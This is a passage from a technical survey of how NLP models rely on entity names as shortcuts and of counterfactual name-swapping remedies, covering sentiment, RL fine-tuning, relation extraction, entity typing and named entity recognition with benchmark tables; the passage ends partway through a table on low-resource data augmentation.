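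The vote can fail when classifiers share a shortcut. If most of them have learned from the same data that "Spielberg" predicts a positive review, the program will count the name as evidence and may edit it out of the negative copy. Jin and colleagues found that the most important words often differ between models. On IMDB reviews, the top five words for each of four models had a word in common less than 9% of the time. But a name with a strong correlation is more likely than most words to be important to several models. Users can add suspect words by hand, but only those they already know about.

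The next table gives BERT's percentage accuracy with and without CoBA. The last column uses film reviews that people rewrote to reverse their sentiment.

| Training data | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Rewritten IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 91.5 | 52.3 |
| With CoBA copies | 94.9 | 95.4 | 87.2 |

CoBA's largest gain is on a test made with the same kind of edit as the new training data, so it probably overstates how much CoBA would help elsewhere. When a model trained on IMDB was tested on SST-2, CoBA raised AUROC from 63.2% to 83.2%. But AugGPT, which has ChatGPT paraphrase the training texts without targeting any correlation, reached 83.0%, so varied wording may explain most of that improvement.

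For gender, CoBA lowered BERT's stereotype score from 58.6 to 51.4, a much larger change than Parihar and colleagues found for either kind of swap. Jin and colleagues don't report a language score alongside it, so it's hard to tell whether the model lost any general ability.

### What entity names still do in large models

Elbouanani and colleagues found in their audit that names still affect large language models when the text clearly gives the answer. The audit covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, with about 1,000 sentence templates per task written by GPT-5.1. Testing sixteen models in three languages with four prompt styles produced about 1.9 billion data points.

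For each sentence, the audit converts a model's label probabilities into a score $s$ that is higher for more favourable labels. It then compares entity $e$ with all other entities in the same sentence $j$:

$$\delta(e,j)=\frac{s(e,j)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across entities. If names had no systematic effect, each entity's average $\delta$ would be close to zero. The table gives the highest and lowest averages, which describe the models' tendencies rather than the entities.

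| Type | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern, +0.55 | Donald Trump, −0.87 |
| Countries | Sweden, +0.62 | North Korea, −1.26 |
| Companies | Google, +0.82 | PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, −0.59 |

Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277, compared with −0.053 for the Global South. Politicians on the left and in the centre scored higher than those on the right, and women scored higher than men. The same patterns appeared in Chinese and Russian, but the effects were less than half as large as in English. Russia and China scored lower in their own languages than in English.

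The direction of an effect could depend on the task. Israel's average was positive on three tasks but −0.427 on the task of classifying whether a country had broken international law. Financial companies scored above average on the product-quality task and below average on the regulatory-violations task. A single correction for each name would therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others, which is a reason to make the swaps in each task's own training data. Swapping Sweden only with Denmark, which scored +0.60, would not help much either.

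The audit's main weakness is that dividing by $\sigma_j$ hides the absolute size of the effect. A probability of a favourable label that varied between countries from 98.0% to 98.2% could give the same standardised scores as one that varied from 20% to 80%. The audit doesn't report how often a name changed the predicted label, so it gives clearer evidence that the models' probabilities depend on names than of how many errors result.

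The synthetic sentences seem to be a reasonable substitute for real ones. For two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between entity scores on real and synthetic text ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. All sixteen models, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, had open weights, so the leading closed models may behave differently.

### Swaps inside reinforcement learning

When a model only assigns labels, a program can easily compare the model's outputs for two versions of a text. Garg and colleagues built this comparison into the training of their toxicity classifier. Chatbot answers are harder to compare because two answers can give the same advice in different words.

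Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied what happens to such answers during reinforcement learning. They used a version called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them for quality, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's stated gender or race. They trained on pairs where both versions deserve the same answer, such as a request for cooking instructions, and in most experiments left out pairs where the group matters, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers.

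When the reward model scored an identical answer under both versions of a prompt, it gave the higher score to the white version 69.0% of the time and to the male version 73.8% of the time. A constant preference of this kind does no harm in GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also slightly favoured answers under the prompt they were written for, which teaches the model being trained to tailor its answers to the group.

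The starting model, a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on prompts that mention no people, treated the groups similarly but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful and more biased. After 1,000 training steps, it had a larger gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions than any of the four alternatives. Three language models used as judges also rated its answers lowest for equal treatment.

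One alternative pushed the model to assign similar probabilities to each next word under both prompts, but small differences still accumulated over a long answer. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model listed general management duties, but for a female executive it added promoting gender inclusion as a core duty.

Another alternative swapped the gendered or racial words in each answer, scored the swapped version under the other prompt and averaged the two scores. But averaging doesn't penalise unequal scores, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 gets a higher result than one with scores of 5 and 5.

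The most successful method compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the answers to them, $r$ the reward and $\tau$ the swap. Training adds a correction that reduces

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

If $x$ mentions a woman and $x'$ a man, the first term compares the scores of the answers written for the woman with the scores of the answers written for the man, after their words are changed to refer to a woman. Both terms are zero if the two sets of answers differ only in the swapped words. Any preference for one prompt over the other cancels, because both rewards in each term use the same prompt.

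This method received the highest ratings for equal treatment, and it improved helpfulness about as much as ordinary training did. Agreement among the judges was only modest after correcting for chance, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any individual rating. Bias rose above its initial level under every method. When Demir and colleagues mixed in prompts for which the group does matter, the gap on yes-or-no decisions was the same as under ordinary training.

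The biggest limitation for entity replacement is that $\tau$ does not change names. It changes "Mr Smith" to "Ms Smith" and "she" to "he", but a woman called Laura would still be Laura after the pronouns in the answer became male. For race, it swaps only the words "black" and "white". The training therefore deals with groups stated explicitly in a prompt, while the associations in the entity audit come from names. Demir and colleagues suggest that a language model could make fuller edits, but it would have to process every answer sampled during training and could introduce other changes.

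### Swapping at prediction time

Matton and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and make the swaps when someone uses it. An editor writes one version of the input for each value of the shortcut, the model makes a prediction for each version, and a program averages the predictions:

$$f(x)=\sum_{s}w_s(x)\,M(\tau(x,s))$$

$M$ is the model's predicted probability, $\tau(x,s)$ is the text with shortcut value $s$, and the weights $w_s(x)$ add up to 1. With uniform weights, the result no longer depends on which version of the text the user supplied, provided the edits are correct.

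In the biography task, a model that has fully learned the 95-to-5 link between gender and occupation multiplies the odds of "attorney" by 19 for a man and divides them by 19 for a woman. If the other words in a biography imply a 60% chance that its subject is an attorney, the model predicts 97% for the male version and 7% for the female version, for an average of 52%. If the other words imply 80%, the two predictions are 99% and 17%, and the average is 58%.

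The average ranks the two biographies correctly, but it is too close to 50%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fixed weights give the best ranking possible without the shortcut, but the probabilities are usually wrong. A more elaborate method gives more weight to versions whose text is more likely under the model. Under stronger assumptions, this also corrects the probabilities.

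The table shows results for biographies with the gender correlation reversed, averaged over six models. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Some models learned to predict both the biographies and the labels, and others only the labels.

| Method | AUROC, text and labels | Calibration error | AUROC, labels only | Calibration error |
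|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.378 | 0.506 |
| Uniform average | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| Average weighted by text probability | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| Balanced training | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.945 | 0.078 |

A uniform average recovered nearly all of the ranking performance of balanced training without changing the model. Weighting by text probability worked well only when the model had also learned to predict the texts. A single version with no sign of gender did about as well as the uniform average, with an AUROC of 0.919 in the first setting and 0.942 in the second. The test set had only 582 biographies, so chance may explain the smaller differences between methods, but the improvement over no swapping is far too large to be due to chance.

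The benefit depends on how strong the shortcut is. Without fine-tuning on the biased biographies, the same models had an AUROC of 0.762, and uniform averaging raised it only to 0.792. Averaging also doesn't always match retraining. It reached 0.676 on judging mathematics solutions with models that had learned only the labels, compared with 0.791 for balanced training.

Swapping at prediction time is most useful when the model can't be retrained, for example because a company uses it through an interface and has neither its parameters nor its training data. It also helps when someone discovers a shortcut after the model is in use, especially if there are few predictions to make or only the ranking matters. A recruiter could use it right away to sort a few hundred biographies.

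Retraining is better if the model has to make millions of predictions or if people will rely on its exact probabilities. Averaging requires a prediction for every version of every text, and usually a language model to write the versions. Gender had two values in this experiment, but a film review could name any of thousands of actors, so the program would have to average over a sample of names. An editing mistake also affects a live prediction directly, whereas a mistake in one training example may have little influence on the model.

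## Relation extraction, where the text should decide

In relation extraction, a model reads a text with two marked names and chooses the relation the text expresses between them from a fixed list, which usually includes "no relation". In "Mary gave birth to Jerry", the answer is that Mary is Jerry's parent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, point out that the relation would be the same with other names, because "gave birth to" determines it. The task therefore seems ideal for fixed-label swaps.

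However, the names alone often suggest the relation. A model that has seen Bill Gates and Microsoft together many times can guess "founder" without reading the rest of the sentence. Two people with the same surname are probably relatives, and a person and a university suggest study or employment. Such guesses are often right. But in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 chose "founder" over "visitor" for the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99".

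To see how much a model depends on names, Wang, Chen and colleagues masked every word except the two names. For three relations, including job title and employer, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model gave the same answer with and without the rest of the sentence more than half the time. This probably overstates the dependence, since the answers of a model that relied entirely on the rest of the sentence would also often match a guess based on the names. A better test is to change the names and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

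### Up to 200 chances to fail

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, built such a test, called ENTRE, and applied it to TACRED. They first found that more than 10% of TACRED's test sentences had wrong entity annotations, such as "Bank of America" marked as a person and "his" marked as an organisation. The 15,509 test sentences had only 420 different subjects, and one of these, ShopperTrak, appeared in 270 sentences. In more than 70% of the sentences, a model could predict the correct relation from the names alone.

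The researchers removed the wrongly annotated sentences, which left 12,419. They then collected the names of 24,933 organisations and 902,007 people from Wikipedia. ENTRE replaces only people and organisations, because swapping miscellaneous names often breaks a sentence. It works as a loop:

1. Run the model and find the sentences that it still classifies correctly.
2. Give those sentences new names of the same type, drawn at random.
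3. Return to the first step, up to 200 times.

LUKE, a 2020 language model with separate representations for entities, scored 72.7 F1 on TACRED but 45.0 on the resulting benchmark, ENTRED. That is a 38% drop, although the paper reports 44%. IRE, a version of RoBERTa that also receives each name's type, fell from 74.6 to 49.3, a 34% drop. F1 on TACRED gives no credit for correctly predicting "no relation".

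These falls are close to the worst case, because the program keeps changing a sentence until the model gets it wrong. If a model fails on a share $p$ of the possible names for a sentence, the chance that it fails at least once in $n$ independent draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.01$ and $n=200$, this is about 87%, so a model that handles 99% of random name swaps in a sentence correctly would still usually fail the test on that sentence.

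The search also tends to keep bad edits. If a new name makes the original label wrong, a model that interprets the text correctly will predict a different one, and the program will count this as a model error and stop. Some of the names it finds are unusually misleading. In a sentence about a loan agreement, LUKE correctly predicted no relation between the two marked organisations. When ENTRE renamed them "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", LUKE predicted that one was a member of the other. The new prediction is wrong, but few random pairs of names would suggest a relation so strongly.

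Single random swaps do less damage to LUKE. Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of swap in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*. In "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", a same-role swap might replace Leonardo with Michelangelo, who appears elsewhere as a creator. A same-type swap might use Barack Obama, who is a person but appears with other relations.

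| Both names replaced by | LUKE's F1 |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 72.0 |
| Names with the same role in the same relation | 64.9 |
| Names of the same type from other relations | 57.3 |
| Names of a different type | 31.7 |

The same-role swap has the smallest effect, probably because the new names still suggest the correct relation. It would be a poor way to make training data, because using the label to choose the name preserves the shortcut. The comparison with unmodified text is only approximate, because the swaps cover the 6,277 test sentences whose names the researchers could link to Wikidata, a public database of facts, while the 72.0 is for the standard test set. The effect also depends heavily on the model. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, fell from 70.8 to 35.1 after the same-type swap.

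Even scores on ENTRED vary between papers. IRE scored 74.6 on TACRED and 49.3 on ENTRED. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model with the same input format, and it also scored 74.6 on TACRED but 68.9 on ENTRED. The ENTRED scores probably differ because ENTRE searched for names that caused IRE in particular to make errors, whereas the other test used a fixed set of names.

### Masking the names or subtracting their influence

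Wang, Hooi and colleagues also compared remedies. The table gives F1 before and after ENTRE replaced the names.

| Method | LUKE, before | LUKE, after | IRE, before | IRE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72.7 | 45.0 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| Names masked, types removed | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Names masked, types kept | 44.9 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Names and types both shown | 72.3 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
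| CoRE | 74.6 | 61.7 | 74.7 | 64.2 |

Entity masking makes the scores stable almost by definition, because a masked sentence looks the same whichever name it contained. But even when the masks keep the entity types, LUKE's score is poor, hardly better than its near-worst case without masking. Removing the types as well is much more harmful, because a model needs them to distinguish "born in city" from "born in country".

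Masking seems to hurt performance much less if the model still sees some real names. In *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) masked half of the names while training BERT. F1 rose slightly on the ordinary TACRED test, from 67.5 to 67.9. On a test set of sentences for which the names alone led to the wrong relation, F1 rose from 57.4 to 61.5.

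In the same experiment, the text contained more evidence than the names, but BERT had to learn to use it without them. After training with half of the names masked, BERT scored 55.8 when it saw only the text with the names masked and 42.9 when it saw only the names. Li and colleagues concluded that names contributed more than text because ordinary BERT also scored 42.9 on names alone but only 36.6 on masked text. However, that model had never seen masked names in training.

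CoRE, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues, leaves the training unchanged and adjusts the model's scores when it makes a prediction:

$$Y_{\text{final}}=Y_x-\lambda_1Y_{\bar{x},e}-\lambda_2Y_{\bar{x}}$$

$Y_x$ contains the model's scores for each relation given the whole sentence, $Y_{\bar{x},e}$ contains its scores given only the names, and $Y_{\bar{x}}$ contains its scores given neither names nor text. These last scores show the model's bias toward certain labels. The researchers choose the two weights using validation data.

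Suppose a sentence says that someone works at Duke University. A model might give "school attended" a score of 3.0 and "employer" 2.6, because people in the training data often appear as university students. Given only the names, it might score them 2.0 and 0.5. With $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0$, the final scores are 2.0 and 2.35, so the model correctly chooses "employer".

CoRE gave both models their best scores after entity replacement, but subtraction may not be the only reason, because the published method also uses entity types to rule out impossible relations. LUKE scored 61.2 when given the types along with the names, close to its 61.7 with CoRE. IRE already had the types and still improved from 49.3 to 64.2 with CoRE, which suggests that either the subtraction or the stricter use of types also helped.

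Wang, Mo and colleagues did not find the same improvement. In their experiment, CoRE lowered RoBERTa's score on ENTRED from 62.3 to 61.2. They suggest this happened because CoRE was meant for balanced classes, and because they had chosen its weights on ordinary development data, whose names differ greatly from ENTRED's. The second problem is likely to arise in practice too. Names help the model on ordinary data, so the weights that score best there may leave much of the names' influence in place.

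### Training on other names

Li and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by training BERT with entity replacement. They used TACRED and Wiki80, which has 700 sentences for each of 80 relations, and replaced names with others of the same type. Of the 200 edited test sentences they checked, including some with changes to other words, only two had wrong labels.

| Training data | TACRED, ordinary | TACRED, replaced | Wiki80, ordinary | Wiki80, replaced |
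|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5 | 57.8 | 86.2 | 78.4 |
| With replaced names | 64.3 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 85.5 |

Replacement closed the gap between the tests on both datasets. The paper's text describes an improvement on the ordinary tests too, but its figures show a loss of 3.2 points on TACRED and 0.3 on Wiki80. The loss may be larger on TACRED because the same names recur so often there that a model gives up more when it stops using them, whereas no pair of names occurs twice in Wiki80. One weakness of the experiment is that the same tool seems to have supplied names for both training and testing, so the model may have become familiar with the replacements.

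### Blurring a name

A random replacement discards everything a name conveys, including useful information such as whether an organisation is a university or a bank. Wang, Mo and colleagues try to keep what similar names have in common. For each token in a name, their method finds the three tokens with the closest embeddings. During training, it replaces the original embedding $e_0$ with a random mixture of the four:

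$$e'=\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_ie_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i=1$$

At test time, the method uses the centre of the region these mixtures cover. The paper's example mixes Bill Gates with Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, which keeps the information that the name belongs to a person and weakens the information that he founded Microsoft. In practice the mixing is cruder, because RoBERTa has embeddings for tokens but not for whole names.

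The researchers tested RoBERTa on relation extraction and SpanBERT on reading comprehension, in which a model searches a passage for the answer to a question. The relation scores are F1 on TACRED and ENTRED. The reading scores are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Training | Relations, ordinary | Relations, replaced | Reading, ordinary | Reading, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
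| Original names | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Names masked | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Names replaced | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Names blurred | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

For relations, blurring did better than replacement on both tests and lowered the score on the ordinary one by only 0.3 points. Using more neighbours didn't always help, because with too many the blurred name also lost useful information. With too few, it stayed too close to the original.

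The reading comprehension result is weaker evidence for blurring itself. The researchers substituted answers in the test, and they applied blurring to training data that already had substituted answers. Substitution alone accounts for 7.7 of the 9.1 points gained on that test, and blurring added the other 1.4.

They made a similar change to prompts for GPT-3.5, whose embeddings they couldn't access. They replaced each name with a placeholder and defined it in the prompt as any of three similar entities, including the original. Each test sentence expressed a different relation from the one its names usually had. GPT-3.5 scored 71.8 F1 with these definitions. With bare placeholders, it never predicted the names' usual relation, but it scored only 37.9. Bare placeholders thus had the same drawback in a prompt as masking has in training.

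Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, add noise to names in a different way. A small network turns each name token's embedding $x$ into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The method then draws a random value around that mean and mixes it with the original:

$$z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon,\qquad x'=(1-\beta)x+\beta z$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the best setting was $\beta=0.5$. Training penalises distributions of $z$ that differ from a standard normal. If every name had the same distribution of $z$, then $z$ would contain no information about the name. Even then, half of the original embedding would remain, so the method limits the model's access to the name but does not remove it.

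The next table gives LUKE's F1 on TACRED, on the financial dataset REFinD and on the biomedical dataset BioRED. Each cell gives the in-domain score, on the original names, followed by the out-of-domain score, on replacement names that don't appear in the training set.

| Training | TACRED | REFinD | BioRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 71.1 / 63.8 | 75.0 / 73.4 | 56.9 / 51.8 |
| Names masked | 63.6 / 61.7 | 71.4 / 71.4 | 53.2 / 40.2 |
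| Names replaced | 66.6 / 60.3 | 74.3 / 72.9 | 56.2 / 46.7 |
| Names blurred with neighbours | 68.6 / 64.8 | 74.5 / 73.8 | 58.3 / 53.4 |
| Variational method | 70.4 / 66.5 | 75.4 / 74.8 | 61.2 / 58.7 |

The variational method had the highest out-of-domain score for LUKE on all three datasets. With RoBERTa, it scored about the same as blurring on the replaced versions of TACRED (67.2 against 67.5) and BioRED (52.5 for both). Its advantage may therefore depend on the underlying model.

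The BioRED result also needs some caution, because the replaced test probably differs from the original in more than the marked names. For example, other mentions of the same entities may differ too. If only the marked names differed, a model that couldn't see them should score about the same on both tests, but LUKE lost 13 points with the names masked.

More surprisingly, plain replacement lowered the out-of-domain score in every column. RoBERTa's score on replaced TACRED was 61.5 with the original training data and 61.2 with replaced names, whereas Wang, Mo and colleagues had found a gain of 3.5 points. The source of the difference is unclear, because Mensah and colleagues adapted the earlier code and the two RoBERTa baselines were close. Mensah and colleagues generated their own replaced test set, which may explain part of it.

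### Documents with twenty names

Relations often span several sentences, and a document can mention many entities, each under several names. Documents in DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts, mention 19.5 entities on average. In *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024) renamed the entities in DocRED and in Re-DocRED, a version with more complete labels.

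Their type constraint is much finer than "person" or "organisation". The program looks up each entity in Wikidata and replaces it with another of the same specific type, such as one record label with another. The new entity must have at least as many names as the document uses for the old one. "Sony Music" and "Sony" can become "Matador Records" and "Matador", so a reader can still tell that both names refer to one company. The program changed more than 92% of the names.

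The best model fell from 79.3 to 57.0 F1 on Re-DocRED, even though the replacement names were not chosen to cause errors. Across the six models tested, F1 fell by 21% to 31% in relative terms on the two datasets. The drop came mostly from missed relations. In one BERT-based model, recall (the share of true relations found) fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, while precision fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%. The relative drop was about twice as large for relations between entities that never appeared in the same sentence as for other relations.

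The new entities were more obscure, so some of this fall may reflect models' trouble reading about unfamiliar entities rather than shortcuts learned from the training labels. The median number of Wikidata relations per entity fell from 81 to 13, and the share of mentions that also appeared in the training set fell from 27% to 7%. Unfamiliar entities could also affect the results from ENTRE, which uses a large lexicon.

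To make the models more robust, Meng and colleagues added one renamed copy $d'$ of each training document $d$ and trained on

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(d)+\ell(d')+\alpha\lVert z-z'\rVert^2+\beta D(p,p')$$

The first two terms penalise wrong predictions on the original and the copy. The others penalise differences between the two versions in the model's internal representation of an entity pair, $z$, and in its predicted probabilities, $p$. On Re-DocRED, the best model's score rose from 57.0 to 68.9 on renamed documents and fell from 79.3 to 77.5 on the original ones.

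Most of the improvement came from the copies. In a BERT-based model, the score on the renamed test was 51.2 without them, 62.1 with the copies alone and 62.8 with all the terms. The researchers used different replacement names in training and testing, so the model couldn't have gained by memorising them. This makes the experiment stronger evidence for direct replacement than Li and colleagues' experiment.

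Large language models of the time had the same weakness even without fine-tuning. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.4 on the original documents and 23.1 on the renamed ones. Adding a renamed version of each example and telling the model to rely on the context raised the scores to 34.3 and 25.1, but the gap stayed about the same.

In *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024) compared augmentation with substitution on Re-DocRED. Their program, CovEReD, picks entities that appear in similar contexts and relations. In one edited document, *London Calling* is an album by the "American rapper Marilyn Manson", which is false but still fits the label.

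Consistency is the share of correctly extracted relations that the model still extracts after the names change.

| Training documents | F1 on original names | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 68.6% |
| Replaced only | 72.4 | 89.5% |
| Original and replaced | 76.3 | 88.3% |

Keeping the original examples in the training data recovered most of the lost F1 and reduced consistency by only 1.2 points. Modarressi and colleagues halved the number of passes through the combined data, so longer training doesn't explain the result. The originals can preserve some of the old correlation, but this seems to have had little effect here. Augmentation looks like the better choice for a model that will mostly read about real entities.

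The consistency scores may also be close to the highest achievable. In a manual check, the edited text supported 45 of 50 relations. If a model followed the text, its predictions would differ from the labels for the other five.

### Naming the type of an entity

Entity typing is the task of identifying what kind of thing a marked name refers to in a particular sentence. In "Last week I stayed in Treasure Island for two nights when visiting Las Vegas", the correct types for "Treasure Island" include "hotel" and "resort", but a leading model predicted "island". Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Your Model Classify Entities Reasonably?*, used counterfactual data augmentation to make models rely more on the sentence.

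They first had a language model predict an entity's types from its name alone. If the prediction was good, they replaced the name with a less revealing one of the same general kind. For example, they replaced Benjamin Netanyahu with the Thai singer Jintara Poonlarp. They also replaced words that overlapped with the label, changed pronouns to names and shortened long phrases. The table gives F1 for BiLSTM, an older neural network, and MLMET, which builds on BERT.

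| Model | Training data | Original test | Debiased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Original | 32.0 | 20.8 |
| BiLSTM | With edited copies | 33.6 | 35.6 |
| MLMET | Original | 48.7 | 47.4 |
| MLMET | With edited copies | 48.9 | 53.0 |

Both models improved on both tests, although MLMET's gain of 0.2 points on the original test is negligible. Its score on the debiased test may be a misprint. The precision and recall reported with it, 54.0 and 47.0, give an F1 of 50.3, so the gain could be 2.9 points instead of 5.6.

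It's hard to say how much entity replacement contributed, because Xu and colleagues trained on all the edits together and made the debiased test with the same kinds of edits. Only 36 of the original test examples had names that the language model could type well on its own. Replacing those names lowered MLMET's score on those examples from 73.5 to 60.0.

Some of the copied labels are also doubtful. One sentence says Netanyahu "asserted" something about a historical figure, and its labels include "politician" and "leader". When Poonlarp's name replaces his, nothing in the sentence shows the speaker is a politician. MLMET predicted "person", "scholar" and "writer", which lowered its score, but a careful reader who had never heard of Poonlarp might well have chosen similar labels.

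## Named entity recognition, where the name itself is labelled

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in text and labelling their types. Replacement programs use taggers to do this. A tagger labels every word. In a common scheme, B marks the first word of a name, I marks any further words of the same name, and O marks words outside names.

| John | lives | in | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
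| B-person | O | O | B-place | I-place |

In named entity recognition, the label describes the name itself, whereas in a film review it describes the text around the actor's name. A replacement therefore keeps the label correct only if it has the same type. "Oslo" can replace "New York" because both are places. In reviews, this constraint mostly kept the edited text sensible. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, give the example "James won the league", where a reader can tell only from the name that the winner is a person. If "Arsenal" replaced "James", the label "person" would be wrong.

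Replacing a name is easier here than in other tasks because annotators have already marked every name and its type. The program only has to adjust the tags when the new name has a different length. For example, Dai and Adel (2020), in *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition*, replace "headache" in a patient report with "neuropathic pain syndrome", so the single tag B-problem becomes B-problem, I-problem, I-problem.

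### What a same-type swap changes

A tagger can use two kinds of evidence, the name itself and the words around it, and either can mislead. If "Obama" is always a person in the training data, the tagger may also label the Japanese city of Obama as a person. A tagger that has learned that places follow "lives in" might label "fear" as a place in "she lives in fear".

Same-type swaps put names into new contexts, which breaks up memorised combinations such as "John" with "New York", but they preserve the links between name and type and between context and type. If "Madrid" is a place in every training sentence, it is also a place in every edited copy, and the name after "lives in" is still a place. In sentiment classification, random swaps made an actor's name about equally common under both labels. In named entity recognition, each name keeps its type, so the swaps do not directly train the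 tagger to rely on context over a familiar name.

However, the effect depends on where the replacement names come from. Suppose a training set has 500 sentences that name 100 people, five times each. If every sentence is copied and the new names are drawn from the training set, the 1,000 sentences still name the same 100 people, and a memorised list would cover them all. If the new names are drawn from a lexicon of 10,000 other names, the copies add almost 490 new people, most of whom appear only once. Memorising names is then a less efficient way to fit the data, and the context becomes more useful.

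### Familiar sentences, unfamiliar names

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, tested how much taggers depend on familiar names. They replaced every person's name in the test set of a standard English news collection with one new name and changed nothing else. They repeated this for 20 names from each country and averaged the results. The table gives F1 on people's names for a recurrent network that reads whole words, one that also reads letters, and BERT.

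| Names in the test set | Words | Words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

All three taggers did better with common American names than with the original ones. With Vietnamese names, their errors were mostly missed names. BERT found only 84.2% of the words in those names, although 98.0% of the words it labelled as part of a person's name were correct. BERT, though newer, did worse than the letter-reading network on Ethiopian and Indonesian names.

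Some of the names are hard for anyone to label. The word-reading network scored 37.9 on "My On", a Vietnamese name that looks like two English words, and 37.8 on "Trinity Washington". But the network also made mistakes where the context makes the correct label clear. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced places and organisations as well, it labelled Tien Phong as a person directly after "the Italian newspaper", and Ha Long Bay as a person after "bottom team".

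In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of changing names and changing contexts. They replaced each name with another of the same narrow class from Wikidata, such as one big city with another. They used BERT to generate less expected nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs for the surrounding text. A RoBERTa-based tagger scored 92.4 F1 on the original test set, 87.2 with new contexts, 63.4 with new names and 58.5 with both.

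This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two changes weren't equally difficult. Lin and colleagues kept only names that the tested taggers got wrong without any context, but chose the new contexts to mislead the weakest tagger. The result with new names still shows that the tagger often failed to work out the type from the context when the name was no help, though nobody could have done so in sentences like "James won the league".

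Ghaddar and colleagues removed that doubt with 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which the nearby words make the name's type clear but a popular tagger had confidently chosen the wrong one. In one, Obama "is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture". BERT scored 92.8 on ordinary news and 75.6 on these sentences. It scored 98.6 on a control set that used the same names in easier sentences, so unfamiliarity with Wikipedia's style doesn't explain the drop. Taggers with a recurrent network trained on top of pretrained representations scored between 28 and 38. Since the collection consists of another tagger's mistakes, such errors must be much rarer in ordinary text.

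Recent fine-tuned models have the same weakness. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark of names in classical Sanskrit, includes 1,227 mentions in which a name has a different type from its usual one. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and the older model MuRIL gave the wrong type to 27% to 33% of these mentions, at least as many as they labelled correctly. They also found a much larger share of the names that had appeared in training than of those that had not.

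### Swaps when labelled data is scarce

Most of the work on training with swaps had a different aim, which was to get more out of a few labelled sentences. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, used three steps:

1. Collect all the names in the training set and group them by type.
2. Pick a name in a training example and replace it with another from the same group.
3. Run a tagger trained on the original examples, and keep the copy only if the tagger labels the new name correctly.

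In a hospital record, for example, "papillary adenocarcinoma" becomes "cataract". The program adds the surviving copies to the originals and trains a new tagger on both. Zeng and colleagues accept factual errors in the copies because a tagger only has to find the diagnosis, not check whether it is right.

They tested this on three Chinese datasets. CNER contains clinical records with disease names, IDiag contains scanned hospital records with diagnoses, and CLUENER contains general text with ten types of name. The table gives the gain in F1 for each number of original training examples. A name counts as found if the predicted span overlaps the correct one and has the right type, so the measure is lenient.

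| Dataset | Model | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNER | LSTM | +11.8 | +14.8 | +15.4 | +8.8 | +6.5 |
| CNER | BERT | +0.4 | +11.1 | +10.3 | – | – |
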